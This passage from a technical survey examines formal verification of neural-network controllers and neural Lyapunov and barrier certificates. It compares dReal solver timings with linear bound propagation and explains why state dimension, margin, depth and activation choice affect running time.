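For a trained network, dReal has to establish that W decreases along trajectories. It searches for a state outside the initial set and within the safety limits where the Lie derivative of W is at least −γ, with γ = 10⁻⁶. If it returns "unsat", W decreases at a rate greater than 10⁻⁶ throughout that region. The Lie derivative must be zero at the equilibrium, but this doesn't produce a counterexample because the equilibrium lies inside the initial set, which the query excludes.

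A γ this small rules out a Lie derivative of exactly zero but does not prevent spurious counterexamples, because dReal may still return "delta-sat" wherever the Lie derivative is within about δ of −γ.

When dReal returns a state, the program simulates the car from there, adds the new data to the linear program and solves it again. This is a small version of the counterexample loop used to train neural certificates, but it adjusts three coefficients instead of a network. It needed between one and three rounds on average. If the linear program has no solution or the loop reaches its limit on rounds, the procedure ends without a conclusion.

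The query is stricter than a barrier certificate needs, because it requires W to decrease over the whole region and not just on one ellipse. Suppose the one-neuron controller is weaker, with h = 0.3 tanh(d + 4θ). The Lie derivative of W is then about +5 at d = 4 and θ = 1.5, so W fails the query. Yet the ellipse W = 1.6 encloses the initial rectangle, and the Lie derivative on it is never above about −0.5. W − 1.6 is therefore a valid barrier certificate, but the program would discard W and look for another candidate.

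In return, the program can choose ℓ later. B and W have the same gradient, so a single "unsat" result covers every level set within the region, and the program can try different levels without repeating the only query that contains the network.

### Choosing the level

The ellipse W = ℓ has to enclose the initial rectangle and stay within the safety limits. Because an ellipse is convex, it encloses the rectangle if it encloses the four corners. In the one-neuron example, W is largest at the corner d = 1, θ = π/16, where it is 1.55. The ellipse extends to |d| = √(4ℓ/3) and |θ| = √(ℓ/3), so the distance limit requires ℓ < 18.75 and the angle limit requires ℓ < 7.4. Any ℓ between 1.55 and 7.4 works. With ℓ = 4, the car never gets more than 2.31 units from the line or turns more than 66 degrees away from it.

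Two more dReal queries check the choice of ℓ, one by searching for an initial state outside the ellipse and the other for an unsafe state inside it. If either finds such a state, the program changes ℓ by binary search and repeats the queries. Once both return "unsat", B = W − ℓ is a barrier certificate and the car is safe for unlimited time, provided the deployed network computes the same function as the formula.

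### How long it took

Tuncali and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times for each of 12 network widths. The table gives averages for six of those widths. The total also includes the simulations, the linear program and the choice of level.

| Neurons | Rounds | Time per decrease query | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.25 s | 55 s |
| 100 | 1.7 | 4.1 s | 35 s |
| 300 | 1.7 | 379.8 s | 746 s |
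| 500 | 1.3 | 379.4 s | 643 s |
| 700 | 1.0 | 19.1 s | 76 s |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 50.4 s | 153 s |

The network with 100 neurons took less time than the one with 10 because it needed fewer rounds; the queries took about as long for both. The peak at 300 and 500 neurons comes from slower queries. Tuncali and colleagues attribute it to dReal's heuristics for splitting and pruning boxes, which usually work quickly but can do badly on particular formulas.

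The design of the experiment also makes an uneven pattern likely. The 30 runs for each width differ in their initial simulations, so each row appears to describe a single trained network. The network with 300 neurons is then a different function from the one with 100, and its weights may make interval bounds loose. For example, 50 tanh(θ) − 49 tanh(θ) equals tanh(θ), but interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately and gets a range 99 times as wide as the true one. A trained network can contain many neurons that nearly cancel in this way, and their number need not depend on its width.

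An average can also hide a few extreme runs. If 29 queries took 20 seconds each and one took three hours, the mean would be about 380 seconds. Training several networks of each width and reporting median times would show whether networks with 300 neurons are generally slow to verify or whether this one was an outlier.

Increasing the width 100-fold, from 10 to 1,000 neurons, increased the time per query 12-fold. This supports the conclusion that the method scales well with width for this car, but some networks between those widths were slow to verify, so the time for any particular network is hard to predict.

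### Why a thousand neurons were manageable

The formula itself suggests an explanation, though Tuncali and colleagues did not test it separately. Written out, the Lie derivative is

2(pd + qθ)V sin θ − 2(qd + rθ)h(d, θ).

The solver splits only d and θ, however many neurons the network has. The network also appears only once in the formula, so the solver doesn't lose precision by bounding several copies of it independently. Since W is quadratic, its gradient is linear, and the formula contains no network derivatives.

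A neural certificate lacks this last advantage. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds on two problems with certificates of two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, and timed out on a third with a certificate of the same size. The plants are different, so the times do not measure the effect of the certificate alone.

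### Deeper networks and a third state variable

The 2018 experiment left open whether the method would work for deeper networks or for plants with more state variables. Two of the same researchers took up both questions in *Learning Deep Neural Network Controllers for Dynamical Systems with Safety Guarantees* (Deshmukh, Kapinski and colleagues, 2020). The team reversed the earlier order by fixing a quadratic barrier first and then training the controller to satisfy it.

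Training adds a large penalty to the training objective when the Lie derivative is positive at a starting state, or a similar penalty based on a short simulation. dReal then searches the surface B = 0 for a state where the Lie derivative exceeds −10⁻⁴. If it returns a small box, the program adds its centre to the starting states and trains again. The objective depends on the worst starting state, so the controller can't improve at a new counterexample by getting worse at an old one.

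This only works if B is a control barrier function, meaning that at every point of the surface, some input makes B decrease. Deshmukh and colleagues give an example where it isn't, using the system x₁' = x₁ + u, x₂' = x₂ with the unit circle as the proposed barrier. At the point (0, 1), the input pushes along the circle, so B = x₁² + x₂² − 1 increases at a rate of 2 for every u, and training the controller can't change that.

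The next table shows their results for tanh networks.

| Plant | State variables | Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | dReal time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2 | 1 | 10 | 7.6 s | 2 |
| Car | 2 | 2 | 5 | 8.7 s | 2 |
| Car | 2 | 3 | 5 | 13.4 s | 4 |
| Polynomial system | 3 | 2 | 5 | 192 s | 47 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 2 | 10 | 699 s | 35 |

Depth made little difference for the car, but these networks are tiny, with at most 15 hidden neurons. Going from two state variables to three seems to add much more time. If the times are totals over all rounds, much of that increase would come from the extra rounds of training, since dReal took about 4 seconds per round for both the car and the polynomial system and about 20 for the bicycle. The final proof probably took longer than the average round, because only an "unsat" result requires a complete search.

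A more serious problem with the bicycle result is that the published ellipsoid contains unsafe states. The controller is meant to keep the tilt, its rate of change and the handlebar angle each within π/3, or about 1.047. The published barrier B contains the term 0.722x₁², where x₁ is the tilt. At a tilt of 1.1 with the other two variables at zero, B is 0.722 × 1.1² − 1, or about −0.13, so this unsafe state lies inside the ellipsoid. Unless the published coefficients contain a misprint, the proof shows that the ellipsoid is invariant but not that the bicycle stays within its limits. The training loop checks only the decrease condition and relies on the choice of ellipsoid to satisfy the other two. Tuncali and colleagues include a query for unsafe states inside the ellipsoid. The same query would have found this error, and it does not involve the network.

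Deshmukh and colleagues could not use the method to verify a network that balances a pole on a moving cart, a system with four state variables. They identified dReal as the bottleneck and expected solvers to improve.

### Larger plants and newer networks

Other researchers have used dReal on plants with up to six state variables, but with simpler controllers. In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) train a controller together with a Lyapunov function. The Lyapunov function is a tanh network, but the controller is almost always linear. dReal took 51 seconds for a hovering ducted fan with six state variables and 458 seconds for a two-link robot with four. In both cases, they slightly relaxed the conditions after training converged to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so neither result fully proves the original conditions.

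In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a controller and a Lyapunov function that each have one hidden layer of 80 tanh neurons. They used dReal with δ = 10⁻⁴ to prove the Lyapunov conditions outside a small ball around the equilibrium for two plants with three state variables each. One is the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, with an added control input. The other is an electromagnet that holds an iron ball in the air.

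These networks are much wider than those of Deshmukh and colleagues, and the certificate is harder to check than a quadratic. But the proofs cover only small regions. The Lorenz proof covers states whose three coordinates are each between −1 and 1, while the uncontrolled system's other two equilibria are at x₁ = ±8.5 and x₃ = 27. For the magnet, the proof covers variations of 1.5 millimetres around a target air gap of 7 millimetres.

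Hu and colleagues also want to prove that the state converges to the equilibrium, so they analyse the inner ball separately. Their argument needs an upper bound on the second derivatives of the closed loop, which they estimate as the largest value among many samples. Sampling can miss the maximum, so this part is not a formal proof. A safety claim does not need this analysis, because dReal has proved that the Lyapunov function decreases throughout the verified region, and any level surface that lies within that region and encloses the ball is therefore a barrier.

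Hu and colleagues fit the plant's equations to data before they train the controller. Measurement errors may make the fitted equations wrong, so the researchers derive a stricter decrease condition that covers every model consistent with the data and an assumed bound on the errors.

### Curved paths

The certificate for the steering car assumes a straight line, although the car's network trained on a path with bends. At a bend, the line's direction jumps, and so does the angle error. In the one-neuron example with ℓ = 4, a car on the path with no angle error can take a bend of up to one radian (57 degrees) and still be inside the ellipse, since W = 4θ² when d = 0. The guarantee then applies to the new segment. After a sharper bend, the car starts the new segment outside the ellipse, where the certificate doesn't apply.

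On a smooth curve, the path's direction changes continuously. For a circle of radius R that bends to the left, the second error equation becomes

θ' = −u − V cos θ/(R − d).

Even with no error, the car must turn at the rate V/R to stay on the circle. If the controller knows the curvature, it can add −V cos θ/(R − d) to the network's output. This cancels the effect of the curvature, so the closed loop is the same as on a straight line, and the old certificate remains valid as long as the steering can deliver the combined output. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) treats a harder version of the circular problem, with a limited turn rate and an unknown disturbance in the angle equation.

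Reed, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Verified Path Following Using Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, calculate how sharply a path can curve while a certificate for a straight path still holds. In their model, the turn rate is proportional to the tangent of the steering angle. Making the Lyapunov function decrease on a straight path requires a tangent of at most 0.15, and the car can reach 1, leaving 0.85 for the curve. Dividing this by the sum of the wheelbase, 0.3 metres, and the largest distance error, 0.8 metres, gives a permitted curvature of 0.774 per metre. The car can therefore follow any path whose radius of curvature is at least 1.3 metres.

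They tested this on a one-eighth-scale car, which drove around an obstacle along a path with a radius of at least 2.5 metres. The certificate guarantees that a suitable steering angle exists at each state, but a separate program has to find it. The program simulates 31 steering angles one step ahead and picks the one with the lowest combined value of the Lyapunov function and a small steering penalty. The SMT solver had checked a linear control law, not this program. In Reed and colleagues' simulation of a circle of radius 4 metres, the controller learned with the certificate had an average steady error of 0.62 metres, compared with 0.16 metres for the program. A proof for a straight path therefore does not ensure that the same controller will follow a curve well.

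A curved path does not necessarily make the solver slow. Chang and colleagues verified a controller that follows a unit circle, with combined distance and angle errors of up to 0.8, and dReal took 0.2 seconds. The problem still has two state variables, and the curvature adds only one term to the equations.

### Controllers with memory

A recurrent network keeps values in memory between time steps, and each of these values is another state variable. Tuncali and colleagues note that their approach also applies to such controllers but would require more complex queries, which they leave to future work. Ten memory values would raise the car system's state variables from two to 12. The quadratic W would then have 78 coefficients instead of three, and the solver would have 12 ranges to split instead of two.

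Deshmukh, Chang, Hu and their colleagues all use controllers without memory. The controller in Gao's powertrain proof is closer to the recurrent case because it has two state variables of its own, but it is not a neural network.

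## What makes the solver's running time grow

dReal's running time is roughly the number of boxes it examines multiplied by the time it spends on each. Adding neurons always raises the time per box, because the solver evaluates the whole formula on every box. This growth is modest: 1,000 neurons in one layer take about 100 times as long to evaluate as ten. The number of boxes can grow much faster. It depends on the number of state variables, the margin and the looseness of the solver's bounds.

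### Counting boxes

Suppose the Lie derivative is at most −m throughout a region. Let L be its Lipschitz constant, so that it changes by at most L times the largest change in any one state variable. In a box of width w, every state lies within w/2 of the centre in each variable, so the Lie derivative is at most −m + Lw/2 anywhere in the box. A solver that knows only L can discard the box if w is below 2m/L. For a region of width D in each of n variables, the number of boxes of that size is

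(DL/2m)ⁿ.

With L = 10, m = 0.05 and D = 2, the boxes must be about 0.01 wide, so each axis is divided into 200. That makes 40,000 boxes for two state variables and 6.4 × 10¹³ for six. At a million boxes per second, the check takes 0.04 seconds for two variables and two years for six.

Each extra state variable multiplies the count by 200 in this example. Halving the margin multiplies it by 4 for two variables and by 64 for six. *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis* (2024) notes that interval analysis is easy to spread over several cores. In this example, however, 200 cores would make up for only one extra variable.

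Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami prove in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* that better bounds reduce the exponent. If a solver also uses the function's slope at the centre of each box and a limit on its second derivatives, the error of its bound shrinks with the square of the box's width, and the exponent n becomes n/2. With a second-derivative limit of 10 in the example above, about 400 boxes are enough for two variables. Six variables need about 1.8 billion boxes, which would take half an hour at the same speed.

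Wei and colleagues tested the difference on a pole balanced on a cart, which has four state variables. When their own algorithm used slopes and curvature, it took 0.35 seconds to show that a Lyapunov function was positive. With only a Lipschitz constant, it had not finished after four hours. They classify dReal as a solver that uses no derivative information.

### What pruning saves

The formula assumes that every box is as small as the tightest state requires. Interval constraint propagation splits only the boxes it can't discard, so it usually needs far fewer boxes. For a barrier certificate, it can also discard every box that the surface B = 0 does not touch. If the surface is flat and spans the region, about 200 boxes remain for two variables and 3.2 × 10¹¹ for six.

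The saving is much larger if the condition is tight at only one state. Suppose the margin is 0.05 there and grows by 1 for each unit of distance from it. The solver can then use larger boxes further away. A rough integral over the region gives about 350 boxes for two variables and 640,000 for six.

Pruning helps much less if the margin is small over most of the surface, as is common for a flexible certificate that closely follows the edge of the safe region. Pruning also fails if the solver's bounds are too loose to discard large boxes even where the margin is large.

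*LyZNet* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) reports an example in which the number of state variables matters less than the margin. dReal checked a quadratic Lyapunov function for a system with ten state variables in 0.19 seconds when each variable ranged from −1 to 1, and in 4.3 seconds for −4 to 4. For −10 to 10, it had no result after 12 hours.

The published equations suggest why. Their only nonlinear terms are four squares, such as 0.1x₁², whose slopes grow with the size of the state. As a result, the margin by which LyZNet's condition holds shrinks from about 0.8 on a ball of radius 1 to 0.2 on a ball of radius 4, and the condition fails at radius 5. In the two smaller regions, the ball reaches the edge of the region before the condition fails. In the largest, it doesn't, so the program has to run queries with margins close to zero to find the biggest ball that passes.

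For the cart and pole, running time also differed greatly between two checks of the same certificate, a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. dReal took 0.17 seconds to prove that the network's output stays below a chosen level on a ball of radius 0.05. It could not prove within an hour that the output is positive over the rest of the region, which is far larger than the ball.

Sometimes the margin vanishes only because of how the condition is written. As *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) points out, an equilibrium satisfies the weakened query for every δ. Liu and colleagues avoid this by separating the linear part of the system from the rest, which turns the one-neuron system into x' = −x + g(x), where g(x) = 2x − 2 tanh(x). If the slope of g is at most G between 0 and x, then |g(x)| ≤ G|x|, and the Lie derivative of x² is at most (−2 + 2G)x².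 So it is enough to prove that the slope of g, 2 tanh²(x), stays below 1. That inequality has a margin of 1 at the equilibrium.

The rewritten condition needs no excluded ball, but it proves stability only up to |x| = 0.88, while the true limit is 1.915. LyZNet used the same approach on a pendulum with a linear controller and took under a millisecond to prove stability from every starting state.

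### How interval arithmetic loses the link between neurons

For x between −1 and 1, the difference of two neurons, tanh(x + 0.1) − tanh(x), ranges from 0.039 to 0.100. Interval arithmetic bounds the first neuron by [−0.716, 0.801] and the second by [−0.762, 0.762], and subtracting these intervals gives −1.48 to 1.56. This range is much wider because each neuron is bounded separately, without using the fact that both have the same x.

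To prove that the difference is positive, the solver has to split the interval. On a box from a to a + w, its lower bound is tanh(a + 0.1) − tanh(a + w), which is positive only if w is below 0.1, so repeated halving ends with 32 boxes. A bound on the slope gives a proof without splitting. The difference is 0.0997 at x = 0 and its slope never exceeds 0.077 in absolute value, so it stays above 0.022 on the whole interval.

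The loss compounds through the layers. Suppose each further layer takes the previous difference d and computes tanh(d + 0.1) − tanh(d).

| Layer | True range | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 to 0.100 | −1.48 to 1.56 |
| 2 | 0.0977 to 0.0991 | −1.80 to 1.83 |
| 3 | 0.0977 to 0.0978 | −1.88 to 1.91 |

The interval bounds stop growing only because tanh levels off. On a small box near x = 0, each layer roughly doubles the interval's width, while the true range shrinks at least thirteenfold. The solver therefore needs boxes half as wide for each additional layer. For a network like this with six state variables as inputs, one more layer multiplies the number of boxes by up to 64.

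Width can slow the solver because interval arithmetic adds up the absolute values of the weights, even where positive and negative weights would cancel in the network. Suppose 1,000 neurons respond to the state in much the same way and have output weights of equal size but random sign. Their weighted sum typically changes about 32 times as fast as one neuron's contribution, but interval arithmetic allows for 1,000 times. Width is still a milder problem than depth, because this overestimate happens once, while each layer multiplies the overestimates of the layers before it. Tuncali and colleagues could verify a steering network with 1,000 neurons in one layer, in a system with only two state variables.

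*Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis*, the companion paper to LyZNet, compares how network depth and width affect dReal's running time. A certificate with 30 neurons in three layers took ten times as long to verify as one with 60 neurons in two layers.

Wei and colleagues provide stronger evidence that loose bounds cause the slowdown. They trained Lyapunov functions for a pendulum with one, two and three hidden layers of 128 neurons, using a type of layer that keeps the network's Lipschitz constant at or below 1, so the deeper networks are no steeper than the shallow one. dReal proved the one-layer function positive in 0.06 seconds and the two-layer function in 55 seconds, but did not finish the three-layer function within an hour. Their own algorithm, which uses the known limits on the derivatives, took 0.03 to 0.05 seconds for each function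 on the same processor.

The extra arithmetic explains only part of dReal's slowdown. Adding the second hidden layer increased the number of multiplications per evaluation about 44-fold, but the running time rose about 900-fold. Adding the third only doubled the multiplications, but the running time rose at least 65-fold. Most of the remaining increase probably comes from dReal having to examine more boxes.

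### The activation function

Tanh suits interval methods because its output stays between −1 and 1 and its slope between 0 and 1. Switching to the sigmoid brings no real advantage. Its maximum slope is only 0.25, but since tanh(x) = 2 sigmoid(2x) − 1, a sigmoid network needs larger weights to compute the same function.

A ReLU neuron is linear on each side of zero, so it gives the solver two cases to consider instead of a curve. With many neurons, the solver may have to explore many combinations of these cases. Chang and colleagues exclude ReLU neurons from certificates because a certificate needs a gradient everywhere.

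Quadratic activations turn the certificate into a polynomial, so an exact solver can be used if the plant and controller are also polynomial. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) did this with up to 200 neurons in one layer, which still add up to a single quadratic. Extra layers raise the polynomial's degree. Verification became harder on larger domains, where squares keep growing while tanh would level off. Polynomial activations are therefore the best choice for an exact solver, and tanh is usually the best choice for dReal.

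### Why a neural certificate costs more than a neural controller

With a quadratic certificate, the Lie derivative contains the controller network once, multiplied by a linear gradient. If the certificate B is itself a tanh network with k hidden layers, its gradient is

∇B = v Dₖ Wₖ ⋯ D₁ W₁,

where W₁ to Wₖ are the layers' weight matrices and v contains the output weights. Each D is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes 1 − tanh² of one layer's neurons. These slopes depend on the state through all the earlier layers, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent. Three slopes between 0.5 and 1, for example, have a product between 0.125 and 1.

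The formula also multiplies the certificate's gradient by the closed-loop dynamics f. If the product is written with one term per certificate neuron, f, including the controller, is repeated in every term. If it is written with one term per state variable, f appears only once, but the certificate's neurons are repeated in every term. Either way, the solver loses precision because it bounds the copies separately.

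An example from Chang and colleagues shows how much the way an expression is written can matter. In it, V = tanh(x₁ + x₂), with x₁' = −x₂² and x₂' = sin(x₁). The Lie derivative can be written as −s·x₂² + s·sin(x₁) or as s·(sin(x₁) − x₂²), where s = 1 − tanh²(x₁ + x₂). For x₁ in [0, 0.5] and x₂ in [0.8, 1], interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of +0.15 for the first form and −0.03 for the second, so only the second proves that V decreases in this box. Since s is always positive, a user could also leave it out of the query, but with several neurons there is usually no common factor to remove.

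In published timings, proving that a certificate decreases took longer than proving that it is positive, though part of the difference may come from the plant and the controller, which only the decrease check includes. For a vehicle following a circular path, dReal took 0.10 seconds to prove that a certificate with one hidden layer was positive and 3.8 seconds to prove that it decreased. With a second hidden layer, the positivity check took 40 seconds and the decrease check ran out of memory.

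### Comparison with a gain schedule

A gain schedule divides the operating range into cells and uses a simple formula in each. If an aircraft's table lists gains for ten speeds and ten altitudes, there are 81 cells, however many other state variables the aircraft has. With six state variables, a linear control law needs six multiplications for each control input, while a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons needs 10,700 multiplications and 200 evaluations of tanh. Checking each cell separately takes 81 queries, but each query covers only part of the region, so together they need not take 81 times as long as one query over the whole region.

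If the gains jump between cells, the solver must also check the 144 internal boundaries. These checks are usually faster than the checks on cells because a boundary has one fewer variable. Blending the gains removes the jumps but multiplies the state by speed and altitude, so for a linear plant and a quadratic certificate, the Lie derivative can have degree four instead of two.

A ReLU network also divides the states into regions, each with a linear formula, but the number of regions grows quickly with the number of neurons and state variables. Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, count 54 regions for ten neurons in one layer and two state variables, which is comparable to a small gain schedule. For 80 neurons and four variables, they count 876,655. The boundaries between these regions can involve every state variable, whereas a gain schedule's boundaries involve only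 those in its table.

Hyperlyve verifies ReLU Lyapunov functions region by region. The function is linear in each region, so it is positive throughout a region if it is positive at the corners. Hyperlyve's check that the function decreases over time gives a weaker guarantee than a solver's "unsat", because it uses a sampling-based optimiser. Wayment and colleagues' guarantee that the optimiser finds the worst state holds only as the number of samples approaches infinity.

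A gain schedule therefore usually takes less time to verify than a network, but the time still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Published dReal timings

The table collects dReal results for neural Lyapunov functions. The times for Wei and colleagues are for the decrease check.

| Source | Plant and number of state variables | Hidden layers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
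| Chang and colleagues, 2020 | pendulum, 2 | size not stated | proved, 0.6 s |
| | two-link robot, 4 | size not stated | relaxed conditions proved, 458 s |
| | ducted fan, 6 | size not stated | relaxed conditions proved, 51 s |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | Van der Pol, 2 | 2 of 30 neurons | proved, 442 s and 973 s for two versions |
| | two-machine power system, 2 | 2 of 30 neurons | proved, 3,375 s |
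| *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis*, 2024 | one subsystem of a network | 2 of 20 neurons | about 60 s |
| | | 2 of 30 neurons | about 200 s |
| | | 3 of 10 neurons | about 2,000 s |
| Wei and colleagues, 2026 | path following, 2 | 1 of 128 neurons | proved, 3.8 s |
| | | 2 or 3 of 128 neurons | out of memory |
| | pendulum, 2 | 1 of 128 neurons | about 989 s in two runs, over 1 h in two |
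| | | 2 or 3 of 128 neurons | over 1 h |
| | third-order system, 3 | 1 of 128 neurons | about 107 s in one run, over 1 h in three |
| | | 2 or 3 of 128 neurons | out of memory |
| | cart and pole, 4 | 1 to 3 of 128 neurons | over 4 h |
| | planar quadrotor, 6 | 1 of 128 neurons | over 6 h |
| | robot arm, 8 | 1 of 128 neurons | over 12 h |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | magnet and Lorenz system, 3 each | 1 of 80 neurons | proved, time not stated |

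The rows from 2020 and 2024 are mainly of historical interest, and the times are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues used a 2020 laptop with a quad-core processor, while Wei and colleagues used a much faster desktop with 64 GB of memory. Chang and colleagues don't state their hardware. They used a tolerance of 0.01, while Wei and colleagues used 10⁻⁶, so the older checks by Chang and colleagues could stop splitting much sooner where a condition was nearly violated.

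The proofs also differ in difficulty. LyZNet searches for the largest region from which the system returns to equilibrium, and its running time includes repeated queries at different levels. Its certificate for the easier Van der Pol system covers 95% of the true region, which leaves little margin near the edge. Chang and colleagues' proof for the two-link robot covers only a ball of radius 0.5.

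Even within one set of experiments, problems with the same number of state variables can have very different running times. Wei and colleagues' pendulum and path-following problems both have two state variables and certificates of the same size, but the pendulum took at least 260 times as long in the runs that finished. The pendulum's region is about nine times as large, and the Lipschitz limit on its controller is 38, compared with 3 for path following. Both differences increase the worst-case number of boxes.

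With four or more variables, the only successes in the table used relaxed conditions, and dReal finished none of the decrease checks on the larger plants in Wei and colleagues' experiments. These failures involved neural certificates, so they do not show that a quadratic certificate would fail for the same plants.

### Finding the cause of a timeout

Changing one part of the query at a time can show why the solver timed out. The tests below are only for diagnosis, since most of them change the claim that the solver checks.

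| Possible cause | Test | Sign that this is the cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | Replace the networks with a linear controller and a quadratic certificate | The query remains slow even with a comfortable margin | Choose coordinates that remove variables, or split the proof |
| Margin | Search only for clearly positive Lie derivatives | The query becomes fast | Lower the level, or retrain with more margin |
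| Width | Compare the interval bound on a one-layer network with sampled outputs on a small box | The interval is much wider | Remove neurons and penalise large weights |
| Depth | Make the same comparison after each layer | The gap grows from layer to layer | Use fewer layers, or limit the Lipschitz constant during training |
| Activation | Fix each ReLU neuron to one of its two cases | The query becomes fast | Use tanh, or a solver for piecewise linear functions |
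| Neural certificate | Run the three barrier queries separately, then try a quadratic certificate | Only the decrease query is slow, and the quadratic speeds it up | Keep the quadratic if it is valid, or rearrange the formula |

The margin test is a good place to start because it changes only one number. If loose bounds are the cause and the controller can't be retrained, the user can try a simpler certificate or a verifier that tracks how neurons depend on the same inputs.

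## Verifiers built for neural networks

A verifier designed for neural networks uses *linear bound propagation*, which bounds each neuron between two linear functions of the state variables instead of two numbers. Terms that cancel in the network can then also cancel in the bounds. ReLU networks allow a second approach, which divides the states into regions where the network is exactly linear and checks the regions one at a time.

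### Two lines for each neuron

To find a lower bound on a network's output over a box of states, the verifier works as follows.

1. **Find the input ranges.** For each neuron, compute the smallest and largest input it can receive from states in the box.
2. **Draw the lines.** On that range, choose one line that stays below the activation and one that stays above it.
3. **Substitute backwards.** Start at the output and replace each neuron with one of its lines, layer by layer, until only the state variables remain. A neuron with a positive coefficient gets its lower line, and one with a negative coefficient gets its upper line.
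4. **Evaluate.** The result is a linear function that lies below the network's output throughout the box. Its smallest value is at a corner, and the signs of the coefficients show which one.
5. **Split.** If that value does not settle the question, cut the box in two and repeat.

The two-neuron network tanh(x + 0.1) − tanh(x), with x between −1 and 1, shows how linear bounds improve on interval arithmetic. Over both neurons' input ranges, tanh(v) stays within 0.082 of the line 0.762v. The first neuron's output is therefore at least 0.762(x + 0.1) − 0.082, and the second's is at most 0.762x + 0.082. Subtracting cancels the x terms and leaves a lower bound of about −0.09. Swapping the upper and lower lines gives an upper bound of 0.24. The true range is 0.039 to 0.100, and interval arithmetic gave −1.48 to 1.56.

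The lower bound is still negative, so the verifier has to split the interval to prove that the difference is positive. Halves are not quite enough, but on each quarter the lower bound is at least 0.03, which completes the proof. This takes four boxes, compared with 32 for interval arithmetic.

A second layer of the same form, tanh(d + 0.1) − tanh(d), takes the first layer's output d as its input. We now know that d lies between −0.09 and 0.24, where tanh is almost straight. Lines of slope 0.97 bound the second layer's output between 0.091 and 0.103 without splitting, whereas interval arithmetic gave −1.80 to 1.83. This network is a favourable case because each layer shrinks differences. In a network that enlarges them, the lines fit less well with each successive layer.

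For smooth activations, halving a box cuts the error of linear bounds to about a quarter, compared with about a half for interval bounds. For a ReLU neuron, the bounding lines are exact if the input keeps the same sign throughout the box. If the input can change sign, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. Smaller boxes leave fewer neurons whose input can change sign.

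The best-known verifier is alpha-beta-CROWN. Its developers, Li and colleagues, explain that one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient and consists mostly of matrix multiplications. A graphics processor can therefore bound tens of thousands of boxes at once. The tool can adjust the slopes of the lines to tighten a bound. To choose which state variable to split, it can multiply the box's width in each direction by the size of that variable's coefficient in the bound. It can also split the input range of a single neuron, which may help when the system has many state variables but only a few neurons make the bound loose.

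### Bounding the Lie derivative

The Lie derivative multiplies the gradient of B by the vector field, and the product of two lines is a quadratic. Verifiers restore a linear bound with the *McCormick relaxation*. Suppose p is at least p₀ and q is at most q₁. Then (p − p₀)(q₁ − q) can't be negative, and multiplying it out gives

pq ≤ q₁p + p₀q − p₀q₁.

The right-hand side is linear in p and q. The other combinations of upper and lower limits give three similar inequalities.

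For the one-neuron system x' = x − 2 tanh(x) on the interval [1.8, 1.9], interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of 0.02 on the Lie derivative 2x(x − 2 tanh(x)). This bound is positive, so the interval had to be split. The derivative is the product of p = 2x, which is at least 3.6, and q = x − 2 tanh(x), which is at most −0.0125. Since q is convex on this interval, it can be bounded above by the line joining its two end values. With this line in place of q, the McCormick inequality gives an upper bound of −0.047, which is the true maximum of the derivative. Because this bound is negative, the interval does not need to be split.

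The gradient of a neural certificate is a product of matrices, one per layer. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues bound this product in the same way. They draw lines above and below the derivative of tanh, 1 − tanh², then multiply the matrices one at a time, starting with the last layer and applying the McCormick relaxation to each product.

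They also need linear bounds on the plant, so for each region of states they expand the plant's equations to first order around the region's centre and use the second derivatives to bound the remainder. A final McCormick step combines the gradient with the plant. The regions are triangles for two state variables, tetrahedra for three, and analogous shapes in higher dimensions. The program evaluates the linear bounds at each region's corners, then either marks the region as proved, finds a real violation, or splits the region along its longest edge.

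One formula in their appendix is incorrect. For a tanh neuron whose input range includes zero, it uses the tangent at the lowest input as the lower bound. If the input ranges from −0.1 to 1, this line reaches 0.99 at an input of 1, where tanh is only 0.76. If the program uses the same formula, some of its proofs could be wrong. A line with the slope of the chord, shifted down until it lies below the curve, is always a valid lower bound.

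### The comparison with dReal

Vertovec and colleagues ran dReal and their own program on the same trained tanh networks. All the networks in the table are certificates, not controllers.

| Plant | State variables | Neurons per hidden layer | Regions examined | Linear bounds | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential and sine terms | 2 | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| Cubic term | 2 | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
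| Aircraft avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timeout |
| Darboux system (polynomial) | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timeout |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

In the two cases that dReal finished, the linear bounds were more than 300 times faster, and dReal confirmed the result. The new program used a graphics processor, but an old and modest one with 6 GB of memory. The difference in hardware alone is unlikely to explain a factor of 300.

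The table also shows that a larger network mainly raised the time per region, while the number of regions rose most with the number of state variables. The Darboux network needs about 15 times as many multiplications as the cart-pole network, and each region took about 22 times as long (16 milliseconds compared with 0.7). With two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the number of regions went from a few thousand for two variables to three million for four. The plants differ, so the growth is not due to dimension alone, but faster bounds have clearly not eliminated the extra computation that more variables require.

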